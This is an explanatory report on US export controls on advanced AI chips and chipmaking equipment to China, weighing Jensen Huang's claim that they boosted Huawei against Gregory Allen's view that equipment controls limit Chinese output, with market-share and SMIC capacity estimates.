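# Do US chip export controls speed up China's own AI chips?

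## What do the controls restrict, and what would count as backfiring?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell China the most advanced chips for training and running AI models, or the machines that make those chips. Officials told sellers from the outset to expect refusals, so for most of this period the requirement has worked as a ban. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, says they are meant to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

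Jensen Huang, who runs the American chip designer Nvidia, argues that the policy backfired by sending Nvidia's Chinese customers, and their money, to Chinese rivals such as Huawei. Gregory Allen, a longtime analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, holds that China had already committed itself to replacing foreign technology with its own, and that the controls slowed it down. BIS heard a worry similar to Huang's when it asked for comments on the first version of the rules. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would take the place of American ones. BIS replied, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

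Chip controls keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, while equipment controls keep Chinese factories from buying the machines they would need to make such chips themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between these two kinds of control.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at Nvidia or Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group that sells Ascend AI chips, first use specialised software to lay out a chip's tens of billions of transistors. The three leading suppliers of that software keep most of their staff in the United States, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen's CSIS analysis of the 2022 rules.

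Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced contract chipmaker. Huawei also used TSMC until 2020 and now relies mainly on SMIC in Shanghai. Both chipmakers build up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some dies fail, and the share that work, called the yield, largely determines how many chips a factory can sell. Each generation of the manufacturing process has a node label such as 7 nm, with lower numbers for more advanced generations.

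Allen told The Wire China in late 2023 that the machines in a chip factory fall into four groups. Lithography machines print the patterns, deposition machines add material, etching machines remove it, and inspection machines check the result. American, Dutch and Japanese firms make most of the best ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and it has never sold one to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

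An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CXMT is the main Chinese challenger. Packaging, the last step of manufacturing, joins the memory and the processor dies into one unit. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in a single package.

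Programmers run AI work on Nvidia chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia and its customers have spent billions of dollars building. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Customers who leave Nvidia have to solve again many problems that CUDA already solves. This helps explain Nvidia's large share of Chinese AI chip sales, which the brokerage Fubon put at 95 percent in 2022.

### From ZTE to the October 2022 rules

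The US government first used its leverage over this supply chain against individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and could buy from American suppliers again in July only after agreeing to a $1 billion fine.

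In May 2020, the United States used a more powerful method against Huawei, called a foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad if the maker used American software or equipment, as every advanced chip factory does. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September. CSIS says this loss drove Huawei's chip-design arm out of the market for several years.

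The October 2022 rules applied to the whole of China. According to guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they took effect in three stages: the equipment controls on 7 October, limits on Americans helping advanced Chinese factories on 12 October, and the chip controls on 21 October. The equipment controls covered machines for making logic chips (broadly, processors) at roughly 16 nm or better and the more advanced kinds of memory. They also covered parts that Chinese firms might use to build such machines themselves.

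The chip controls both helped and hurt Chinese chip designers. They took Nvidia's best products off the Chinese market, which helps Chinese firms sell their own chips. But they also applied to foreign factories, so Chinese firms could no longer have TSMC make their high-end AI chips. That left SMIC, whose room to grow depends on the equipment controls. Allen himself accepted in 2022 that a ban on chip sales alone would have strengthened China's designers.

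### The A800 and H800

For the first year, the chip controls had a loophole. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, so a powerful chip with slower connections could be exported without one. BIS included the connection limit because AI developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, which sit idle for part of the time if the links are slow. It hoped the rule would restrict data-centre chips but not video game consoles.

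Summaries of the power test give different limits because they use different units. CSIS puts the limit at 300 trillion operations a second. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), sets it at 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches that with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, so the CSIS figure is right for 16-bit work. The limit for the connection test is 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions.

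Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. It narrowly failed both tests, and the newer H100 failed them by a wide margin. Nvidia had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales from China, according to Fortune (2023), and it responded with two chips, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing power but had slower links. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second. For the H800, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* cites a Reuters report that the speed was cut by about half.

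| Chip | Power score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) | Licence needed for China, 2022 test | Licence needed for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | No | Yes |

American officials had expected any such redesign to take years, and had assumed that Chinese buyers would use the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing some of these fuses, according to industry sources cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The H800 required some light re-engineering.

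Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until autumn 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though this includes chips with little use in AI. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said it had stocked enough A800s and H800s to last several years. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s.

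In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. Export Compliance Daily reported that the new rules require a licence for any chip with a power score of at least 4,800, which includes both the A800 and the H800. They also require one for chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. This second limit is meant to stop buyers from wiring many small chips together to do the work of one big one. BIS can still review some weaker chips that fall below these limits. Nvidia later designed another product for China, the H20, around the new thresholds.

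Until late 2023, the chip controls gave Chinese companies little practical reason to switch to Huawei, because they could still legally buy chips close to Nvidia's best. Some may have switched because they feared further controls. Allen complained to The Wire China that the early controls scared China into speeding up its search for substitutes, while much of the equipment Washington wanted to withhold still got through.

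BIS tightened the equipment controls in the same month, adding more types of machine. According to Allen, a new standard for American content also effectively blocked Dutch sales of the better DUV lithography machines. He expected this to make it harder for SMIC to multiply its output, but not to shut down its existing 7 nm production.

### Memory, foundries and rented computing

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. This doesn't hurt Nvidia, which packages its memory outside China, but Huawei has to find a source of HBM. The same rules also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment.

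BIS's January 2025 foundry rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from getting restricted chips made abroad by describing them as something else. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires contract factories ("foundries") and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the designer has approved status or the foundry or packaging firm can show otherwise by one of a few permitted routes.

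The US has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some sales to China of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The newest rule covers chips outside China. Since 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence to put restricted chips in its own overseas data centres, but it could still rent computing time in data centres owned by others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)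 gives the threshold as a combined power score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100 chips, a small installation by current standards, and operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several linked sites.

Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Foundries now have fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption.

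Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst's estimate in Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas supply would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

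### Four meanings of "backfired"

People who say that the controls backfired may be pointing to any of four outcomes.

One is that Huawei holds a larger share of the Chinese market. Nvidia's share has certainly fallen. Fubon estimated it at 95 percent for 2022, and Kok and colleagues quote an estimate of 55 percent for 2025. Chinese suppliers presumably gained most of the share Nvidia lost.

Another is that China tries harder and spends more. This is hard to attribute to the 2022 rules, because the effort started earlier. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC had 800 employees working full time on removing American technology from its supply chain, Allen told The Wire China. Effort can also be wasted, and China's chip subsidies have a long record of corruption.

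A different claim is that China has more or better chips of its own than it would have had without the controls. Some people instead make the claim about total compute, meaning all the processing power in China, wherever it came from. Smuggled Nvidia chips add to that total even if Huawei makes no more chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

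In this report, the controls count as backfiring only if they lead China to make more or better chips than it otherwise would have. We use this test because Huang claims the controls built up a rival industry, and market share and subsidies don't measure what an industry can make.

An invented example shows how much these outcomes can differ. Suppose that without controls Chinese customers would buy 1,000,000 chips a year from Nvidia and 250,000 from Huawei, all equally good, giving Huawei 20 percent of the market. With both kinds of control in place, Nvidia's sales drop to 100,000. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, because its factory cannot buy enough machines and makes only 200,000 chips. Huawei's share has still risen to 67 percent, and Beijing may well have doubled its subsidies. But China has 50,000 fewer domestic chips than it would have had without controls, so the controls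 have not backfired.

If extra money and urgency had instead raised Huawei's output to 300,000 chips, the controls would have backfired, even though the total number of chips reaching Chinese buyers would still have fallen by more than two thirds.

Much therefore depends on whether Huawei's factories can make more chips when demand rises. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who put SMIC at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026. When a factory is that full, extra demand mostly lengthens the queue until more machines arrive.

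The comparison with what would have happened without the controls also needs a date and a baseline. The controls could reduce China's chip output in 2026 but raise it in 2032, if sales to customers who now have to buy Chinese chips fund new factories. "Without the controls" might mean without any of them, or with Nvidia's chips sold freely but chipmaking machines still withheld. The second is closer to what Huang has pressed for in Washington. The choice of baseline can change the answer, because a chip ban may raise Huawei's output even if the two kinds of control together reduce it.

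## Why does Jensen Huang say the controls help Huawei, and what is the reply?

Huang argues that a ban on Nvidia's chips leads Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips instead. A data centre in Shanghai that had planned to buy from Nvidia still needs chips, and the next best it can get come from Huawei or a smaller Chinese designer such as Cambricon. If it chooses Huawei, the money it had set aside for Nvidia helps pay Huawei's engineers.

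A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers customers they could not win before. Until the controls, few customers wanted Chinese AI chips because Nvidia's were better, and with few customers the designers could not easily improve. Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the designer sells ten thousand or a million, so a small seller has less to spend on the next one. Customers also help improve the software. Every company that moves its work to Huawei's CANN software finds bugs, writes missing code and trains staff to use it, which makes the move easier for the next company. Before the controls, nearly all of that unpaid help went to Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

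Huang told reporters in Taiwan in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure." He said the policy had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development", according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025). As evidence, he cited a fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, Axios reported from the same event. A week later he told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and that American companies were effectively shut out of it.

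He made much the same case in December 2026, with more emphasis on who sets the world's standards. In remarks prepared for two House committees, he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could build its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him warning against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) summarises his position as being that sales to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Much of that dependence would come from CUDA, since a lab that has written its software for CUDA has a reason to buy Nvidia again.

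Huang is defending licensed sales to China of chips a step or more behind the best. He accepts that national security requires some limits, and in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

### Allen made the argument first

Allen described the same reasoning in October 2022, at the start of his CSIS paper on the new rules. At the beginning of September, the US government had told Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, to stop selling their best AI chips to China, and the public knew nothing more for five weeks. Critics said the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers and give them the scale they needed, so China would suffer in the short term but gain in the long term. Nvidia's investors worried about the same thing, because Chinese companies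 now had a strong incentive to work together on an alternative to CUDA.

Allen called this reasoning sound. He thought it showed that the September policy was incomplete, and that the 7 October rules completed it by using four American "chokepoints" at once: AI chips, chip-design software, chipmaking equipment, and its components.

A Chinese company trying to replace Nvidia would face US controls at every stage, a policy Allen described as "strangling with an intent to kill". It needs design software, which the United States already refused to about 28 listed Chinese organisations. It could design a chip with a pirated old copy, but it would still need a factory to make the chip. The rules forbid TSMC to do so, and a foreign factory that ignores them risks losing its own supply of American machines. A Chinese factory cannot buy the advanced machines it needs to expand, and it also loses the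 American engineers who used to repair the ones it has. The rules also block the American parts China could use to build its own machines.

If these controls work, Huawei may gain Nvidia's former customers, as Huang says, but it cannot deliver chips that SMIC lacks the machines to make. There are already signs of such a shortage. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who says that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips.

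Allen expected the equipment controls to restrict Chinese chipmaking much more than they did. In 2022 he wrote that SMIC had only just reached mass production at 14 nm and that the rules were an attempt to shut down that production line. He also noted that year that China was buying machines well beyond its immediate needs, and said the consequences were not yet clear. In his March 2025 paper for CSIS, he reported that SMIC had been making 7 nm chips since July 2021 and was about to expand.

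### Leaks, practice and software

Allen's sources told him in 2025 that a shortage of American etching, deposition and inspection machines was limiting SMIC's 7 nm output. SMIC had already stocked up on Dutch lithography machines. Three other Chinese factories, one of them Huawei's, had legally bought the types of American machines SMIC lacked, because the rules restricted them only for certain buyers and uses. Two of these factories, SiEn and Pensun, had assured their suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, but they never had enough customers to use all their machines. SMIC negotiated to buy the spare ones in late 2024 and completed the deal in early 2025. Huawei had also used shell companies to get more than two million AI processor dies from TSMC.

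With those machines installed, SMIC can fill more of its orders, and Huang's mechanism starts to work again. Allen's answer is tighter rules and a better-funded enforcement agency, while Huang's is more licensed sales. But Allen comes close to Huang when he says the worst choice for Washington is to regulate aggressively with large loopholes and weak enforcement. He thinks that describes much of what the first Trump administration and the Biden administration did.

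Orders can also help a factory that is already full. Engineers learn to reduce defects by running wafers and studying the results, as Allen notes, so a production line that stays busy improves faster. His sources said that about one in five of the Huawei AI dies SMIC made in early 2025 worked. Customers would have little reason to pay for that waste if they could freely choose Nvidia, but without that choice they fund the production SMIC learns from.

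Software is the biggest gap in Allen's 2022 answer, because Huawei can improve CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, without lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that even Huawei's employees found CANN "difficult and unstable to use", and DeepSeek concluded after testing it that a workable alternative to Nvidia was years away. Some of the Ascend chips already in Chinese data centres were underused because too few AI models could run on them. More users would therefore make the existing chips more useful, even if production did not increase.

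Allen accepts that CANN could catch up with time and investment. He compares it with Google's move from Nvidia's chips to its own, which took two to three years to show benefits even with heavy spending on new software. Chip shortages also slow the process, because companies still waiting for Ascend chips aren't helping to fix CANN. Even so, Huang's argument seems hardest to answer on software. The controls gave Chinese programmers a reason to do tedious work that CUDA had let them skip, and the equipment rules do little to stop them.

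### Wanting independence and getting it

Allen (2025) admits that American pressure made China want its own chips more. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he told a Senate subcommittee that the 2018 ban on sales to ZTE made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders. Beijing directed local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip industry. The memory maker YMTC began its campaign to drop American suppliers in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, because it feared future controls.

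He denies that a stronger desire for independence proves faster progress towards it. China came to dominate solar panels without American export controls, and he thinks a technology's difficulty predicts China's progress better than the controls do. In an earlier essay, CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he compared the complexity of each of nearly a dozen types of chipmaking machine to that of the James Webb Space Telescope, and wrote that "China could spend a trillion dollars and still fail."

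This is a fair point about lithography, where China lacks decades of accumulated know-how. It is weaker where China mainly lacks effort, as may be true of CANN. And if fear of controls was enough to make YMTC act, the controls may have changed Chinese behaviour well before they cut off any particular product.

Allen says much of China's desire for its own chips predated the export controls. China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan aimed to replace imported chips in key industries. Later the Communist Party ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to get rid of foreign technology within three years. Huawei was well placed to supply them. In 2019 it launched its Ascend 910 AI chip, made by TSMC at 7 nm, a year before Nvidia had a 7 nm AI chip on sale. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC.

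Allen says that Nvidia was a major beneficiary of that decision. In ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the controls and was "competing just fine". But part of that lead, though nobody can say how much, probably came from that earlier control, which had taken Nvidia's most dangerous Chinese competitor out of the market.

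### The submarine comparison

To rebut Huang, Allen asked the senators to imagine the United States selling nuclear submarines to China without restriction. By Huang's logic, America's lead in submarines would grow, because American shipyards would earn more money for research and China would have less reason to invest in its own submarines. Allen thinks this is absurd. In his view, China would buy the submarines, take them apart to copy the technology, and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the sales to continue.

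The example shows that selling a rival your best technology preserves your lead only if the rival responds by putting less effort into developing its own. But AI chips differ from submarines in ways that support Huang's argument. A navy is a single customer that follows government orders, whereas Chinese internet companies chose their own chips before the controls and mostly chose Nvidia's, regardless of the state's plans. Submarines also have no equivalent of CUDA to tie the buyer to the seller. And taking an Nvidia chip apart would not help SMIC much, because its main problem is manufacturing.

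The comparison works better for chipmaking machines, which Chinese engineers can study and copy and which directly increase what China can make. Allen applies it only to those machines in the CSIS website's version of his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, but the Senate's copy also includes AI chips.

### Who would have got the chips?

Huang also says that the controls cost American companies revenue they could have spent on research. Nvidia reported $17 billion in sales to Chinese customers in the year to January 2025. Allen replied in March 2025 that every chip TSMC could make for Nvidia since 2022 had several willing buyers, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, most likely an American one. He cited Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, who recalled that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips over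 dinner.

This largely answers the complaint about lost revenue for those years. The complaint may be similarly weak for chipmaking machines. ASML's finance chief told analysts in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from total world demand for wafers and doesn't mind which country produces them.

The shortage argument doesn't answer Huang's main claim, because Nvidia can sell every chip it has to Americans while Huawei picks up the Chinese customers Nvidia left behind. The argument also doesn't always hold for chips already set aside for China. Nvidia took a $400 million charge on H200s in the first half of its 2027 financial year, when Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling all the chips it had licences for. In the longer term, TSMC can build more factories if it expects more demand. Washington has accepted part of Allen's point by making an adequate supply for American buyers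 a condition of selling H200s to China.

If Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes without China, its commercial interest there is mostly about the future. It wants to keep Chinese customers on CUDA and to have another large market if American demand ever weakens. It also wants to prevent Huawei from growing strong enough to compete with it in other countries.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite side. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he said in a policy statement in July 2026, and Anthropic has also called for stronger action against smuggling. Like Huang, Amodei may well believe what he says, but he also has a commercial interest. Anthropic's Claude models compete with those of Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which would be stronger competitors with more Nvidia chips. Anthropic also needs vast amounts of computing power,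 so in a shortage it benefits when fewer chips go to China.

### Washington lets Nvidia sell again

Since 2025 the United States has tried something close to Huang's remedy, twice.

The first attempt involved the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the 2023 limits. Allen had earlier described such sales as a deliberate part of the policy, because they forced Chinese designers to keep competing with foreign chips at the lower end of the market. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, a month before Huang called the controls a failure, and allowed them again that August. But Chinese authorities had reportedly blocked imports and were investigating whether the chips contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders tamper with them, according to The National (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

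In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government, as MeriTalk reported. White House officials had apparently accepted a version of Huang's argument. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors competition with China, cites a report that the officials were impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and judged that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Withholding the H200 seemed less useful if Huawei was already that good.

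Huawei's system, though, combines 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many, which is a serious drawback for a country short of chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected that Huawei was still far behind. He added in *Moolenaar* (2025) that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to have come from Taiwan and South Korea, not from Chinese factories.

American officials had approved H200 licences for some Chinese customers by May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But Nvidia was forecasting no revenue from China, and that month Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. In the three months to late July, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less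 than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

In early November 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has the same raw processing power as an H100, so the shipment equaled about 60 percent of the overseas computing that the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese firms to be able to rent at year's end. Later that month, while Huang was briefly out of his job, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had US approval.

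Huang says Washington allowed the sales too late, when Chinese rivals had already become "giants" and Beijing no longer wanted Nvidia's help. Allen's testimony suggests a different explanation, that no American policy could persuade China to give up its goal of independence. Beijing has since turned away hundreds of thousands of good chips while its own companies were waiting for worse ones.

Both explanations fit what happened, because the reopening came after three years of controls and so cannot show what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted Nvidia. The years before 2022 give Huang some support, because China already had plans for self-sufficiency but still let its companies buy almost all their AI chips from Nvidia. The controls are the obvious candidate for why Beijing later changed its mind about those purchases.

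Huang's claim that the controls help Huawei is stronger than his case for licensed sales as the remedy. If Chinese buyers have learned from the controls that Washington can cut them off at any time, a new licence won't change that. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that the main lesson for China was not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Licensed sales might still keep some Chinese programmers on CUDA, but only if Beijing lets the chips in.

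## Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei has taken customers from Nvidia since 2022, though analysts disagree about how many. Fubon estimates that Nvidia had 95 percent of the Chinese market in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the same figure in interviews, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* presents it as Nvidia's own claim. Most of the later figures come from IDC, a market research firm that counts the AI cards each supplier ships. IDC counted about 4 million shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and about 812,000 from Huawei.

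Nvidia's and Huawei's shipments were much closer in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The research firm Bernstein thinks Huawei had already caught up in 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
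|---|---|---|---|
| Fubon | 2022 | 95% | not given |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |

Bernstein's estimates, which ABC News reported in June 2026, may measure revenue instead of cards. Its forecast of an 8 percent share for Nvidia is already wrong if measured in cards, because 8 percent of a 4-million-card market would be 320,000 cards, and Nvidia shipped twice that by the end of June.

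In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei relied on its own data and acknowledged that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect. Xu and IDC could both be right, because Nvidia led by only 106,000 cards in the first half, and at the rate both companies' sales were changing, Huawei could have passed it over the summer.

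IDC's figure for Nvidia is puzzling, because Nvidia was forecasting no revenue from China by May and shipped very few H200s there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If IDC left out smuggled chips, Nvidia's real share is higher. Nanos and colleagues believe 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which would be roughly a million chips at one to two kilowatts each. They also point out that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Part of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records only their first destination.

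Even an accurate market share wouldn't show how many chips Huawei can make. Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million cards in the first half of 2025. If it had shipped that many again in 2026, Huawei's share would have been 23 percent instead of 28 percent, even though Huawei's output would have been the same.

Huawei's shipments grew, but most of the growth came early. Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 cards in the first half of 2025. Subtracting those from IDC's total for the year leaves about 500,000 for the second half. Shipments then rose only about 15 percent in the first half of 2026.

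### How many chips SMIC could make

Allen's March 2025 paper for CSIS contains the numbers needed to estimate a rough upper limit on Chinese production. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C covers about 666 square millimetres. Each wafer has room for about 80 whole dies, because some space at its round edge is wasted.

SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. That would give 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would work at a 20 percent yield. Each 910C chip needs two dies, so that would be enough for 400,000 chips. About a quarter of those fail during packaging, which would leave about 300,000 a month.

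| 7 nm wafers a month | Yield | Working dies a month | Finished 910Cs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (early 2025) | 20% | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| 50,000 (target for end of 2025) | 20% | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 1,600,000 | 600,000 |

The 40 percent yield comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report. Allen's sources said the figure was wrong, and he suspects it included dies that work at reduced performance. SMIC could plausibly reach 40 percent eventually, since Nvidia's yield of flawless dies was only about 41.5 percent when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Large dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a random defect. SMIC's yield for much smaller phone processors is 50 to 70 percent.

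These figures are ceilings because they count all of SMIC's 7 nm capacity as going to Ascend chips. Huawei also needs that capacity for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 averaged about 95,000 cards a month, roughly a third of the 300,000. SMIC may have given Ascend chips only about a third of its 7 nm capacity, or it may have missed its wafer target. The comparison is rough because Huawei has since moved on to the Ascend 950.

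### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Some of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 were designed in China but used dies made in Taiwan. Huawei obtained 2 million dies from TSMC through shell companies, enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. It shipped 812,000 AI cards in 2025. If they had all been 910Cs, the TSMC dies could have supplied more than nine-tenths of them.

The true proportion was probably lower, because Huawei may have used some of those dies in 2024 and SMIC was making dies of its own throughout. But Huawei's 2025 sales can't prove that the controls created a Chinese chip industry unless the dies from Taiwan are subtracted, and nobody outside Huawei knows how many there were.

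Much of the memory was foreign too. Bloomberg reported Washington's plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory in August 2024, four months before the rule took effect. Huawei stocked up in the meantime, mostly from Samsung, and Allen's sources said it had enough for at least a year. In Allen's view, the delay gave up the advantage of surprise.

Figures for 2026 are a better test of Chinese manufacturing, since both stockpiles should be running down. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip to use memory the company designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), although Huawei has said little about how that memory is produced. If SMIC made most of the dies in the 572,000 cards of early 2026, Chinese factories are producing far more AI chips than two years earlier. Sales figures would understate this growth, showing only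 a modest rise since late 2025, because SMIC's dies would have been replacing TSMC's.

### How good are the chips?

Industry analysts told ABC News that Huawei's Ascend 950 is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. That is a clear advance on the 910C, which DeepSeek reportedly found to deliver about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running trained models. But the H200 has the same raw processing power as the H100, which Nvidia was about to ship when the October 2022 rules came out. On that measure Huawei is about four years behind, and Nvidia has since released a newer generation, Blackwell.

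Huawei says each new generation will double the computing power of the last. It plans to release the first version of the Ascend 960 in early 2027 and the 970 in 2028. The 980 is due in 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Doubling every year or so would be quick, but Nvidia will also be improving its chips.

Meanwhile, Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its newest systems will soon connect as many as 100,000 in one cluster. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks such designs are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. But they also need more chips to do the same work, and China is short of chips, though it has plenty of electricity to run them.

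The gap is widest in training, when developers build a model. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers had more than half the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Chinese labs increasingly train a model on Nvidia's chips and then run it on domestic ones.

### A market short of chips

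The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, equal to more than a quarter of the cards Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Xu said Huawei can't meet demand even within China, so it is supplying only a limited number of customers abroad.

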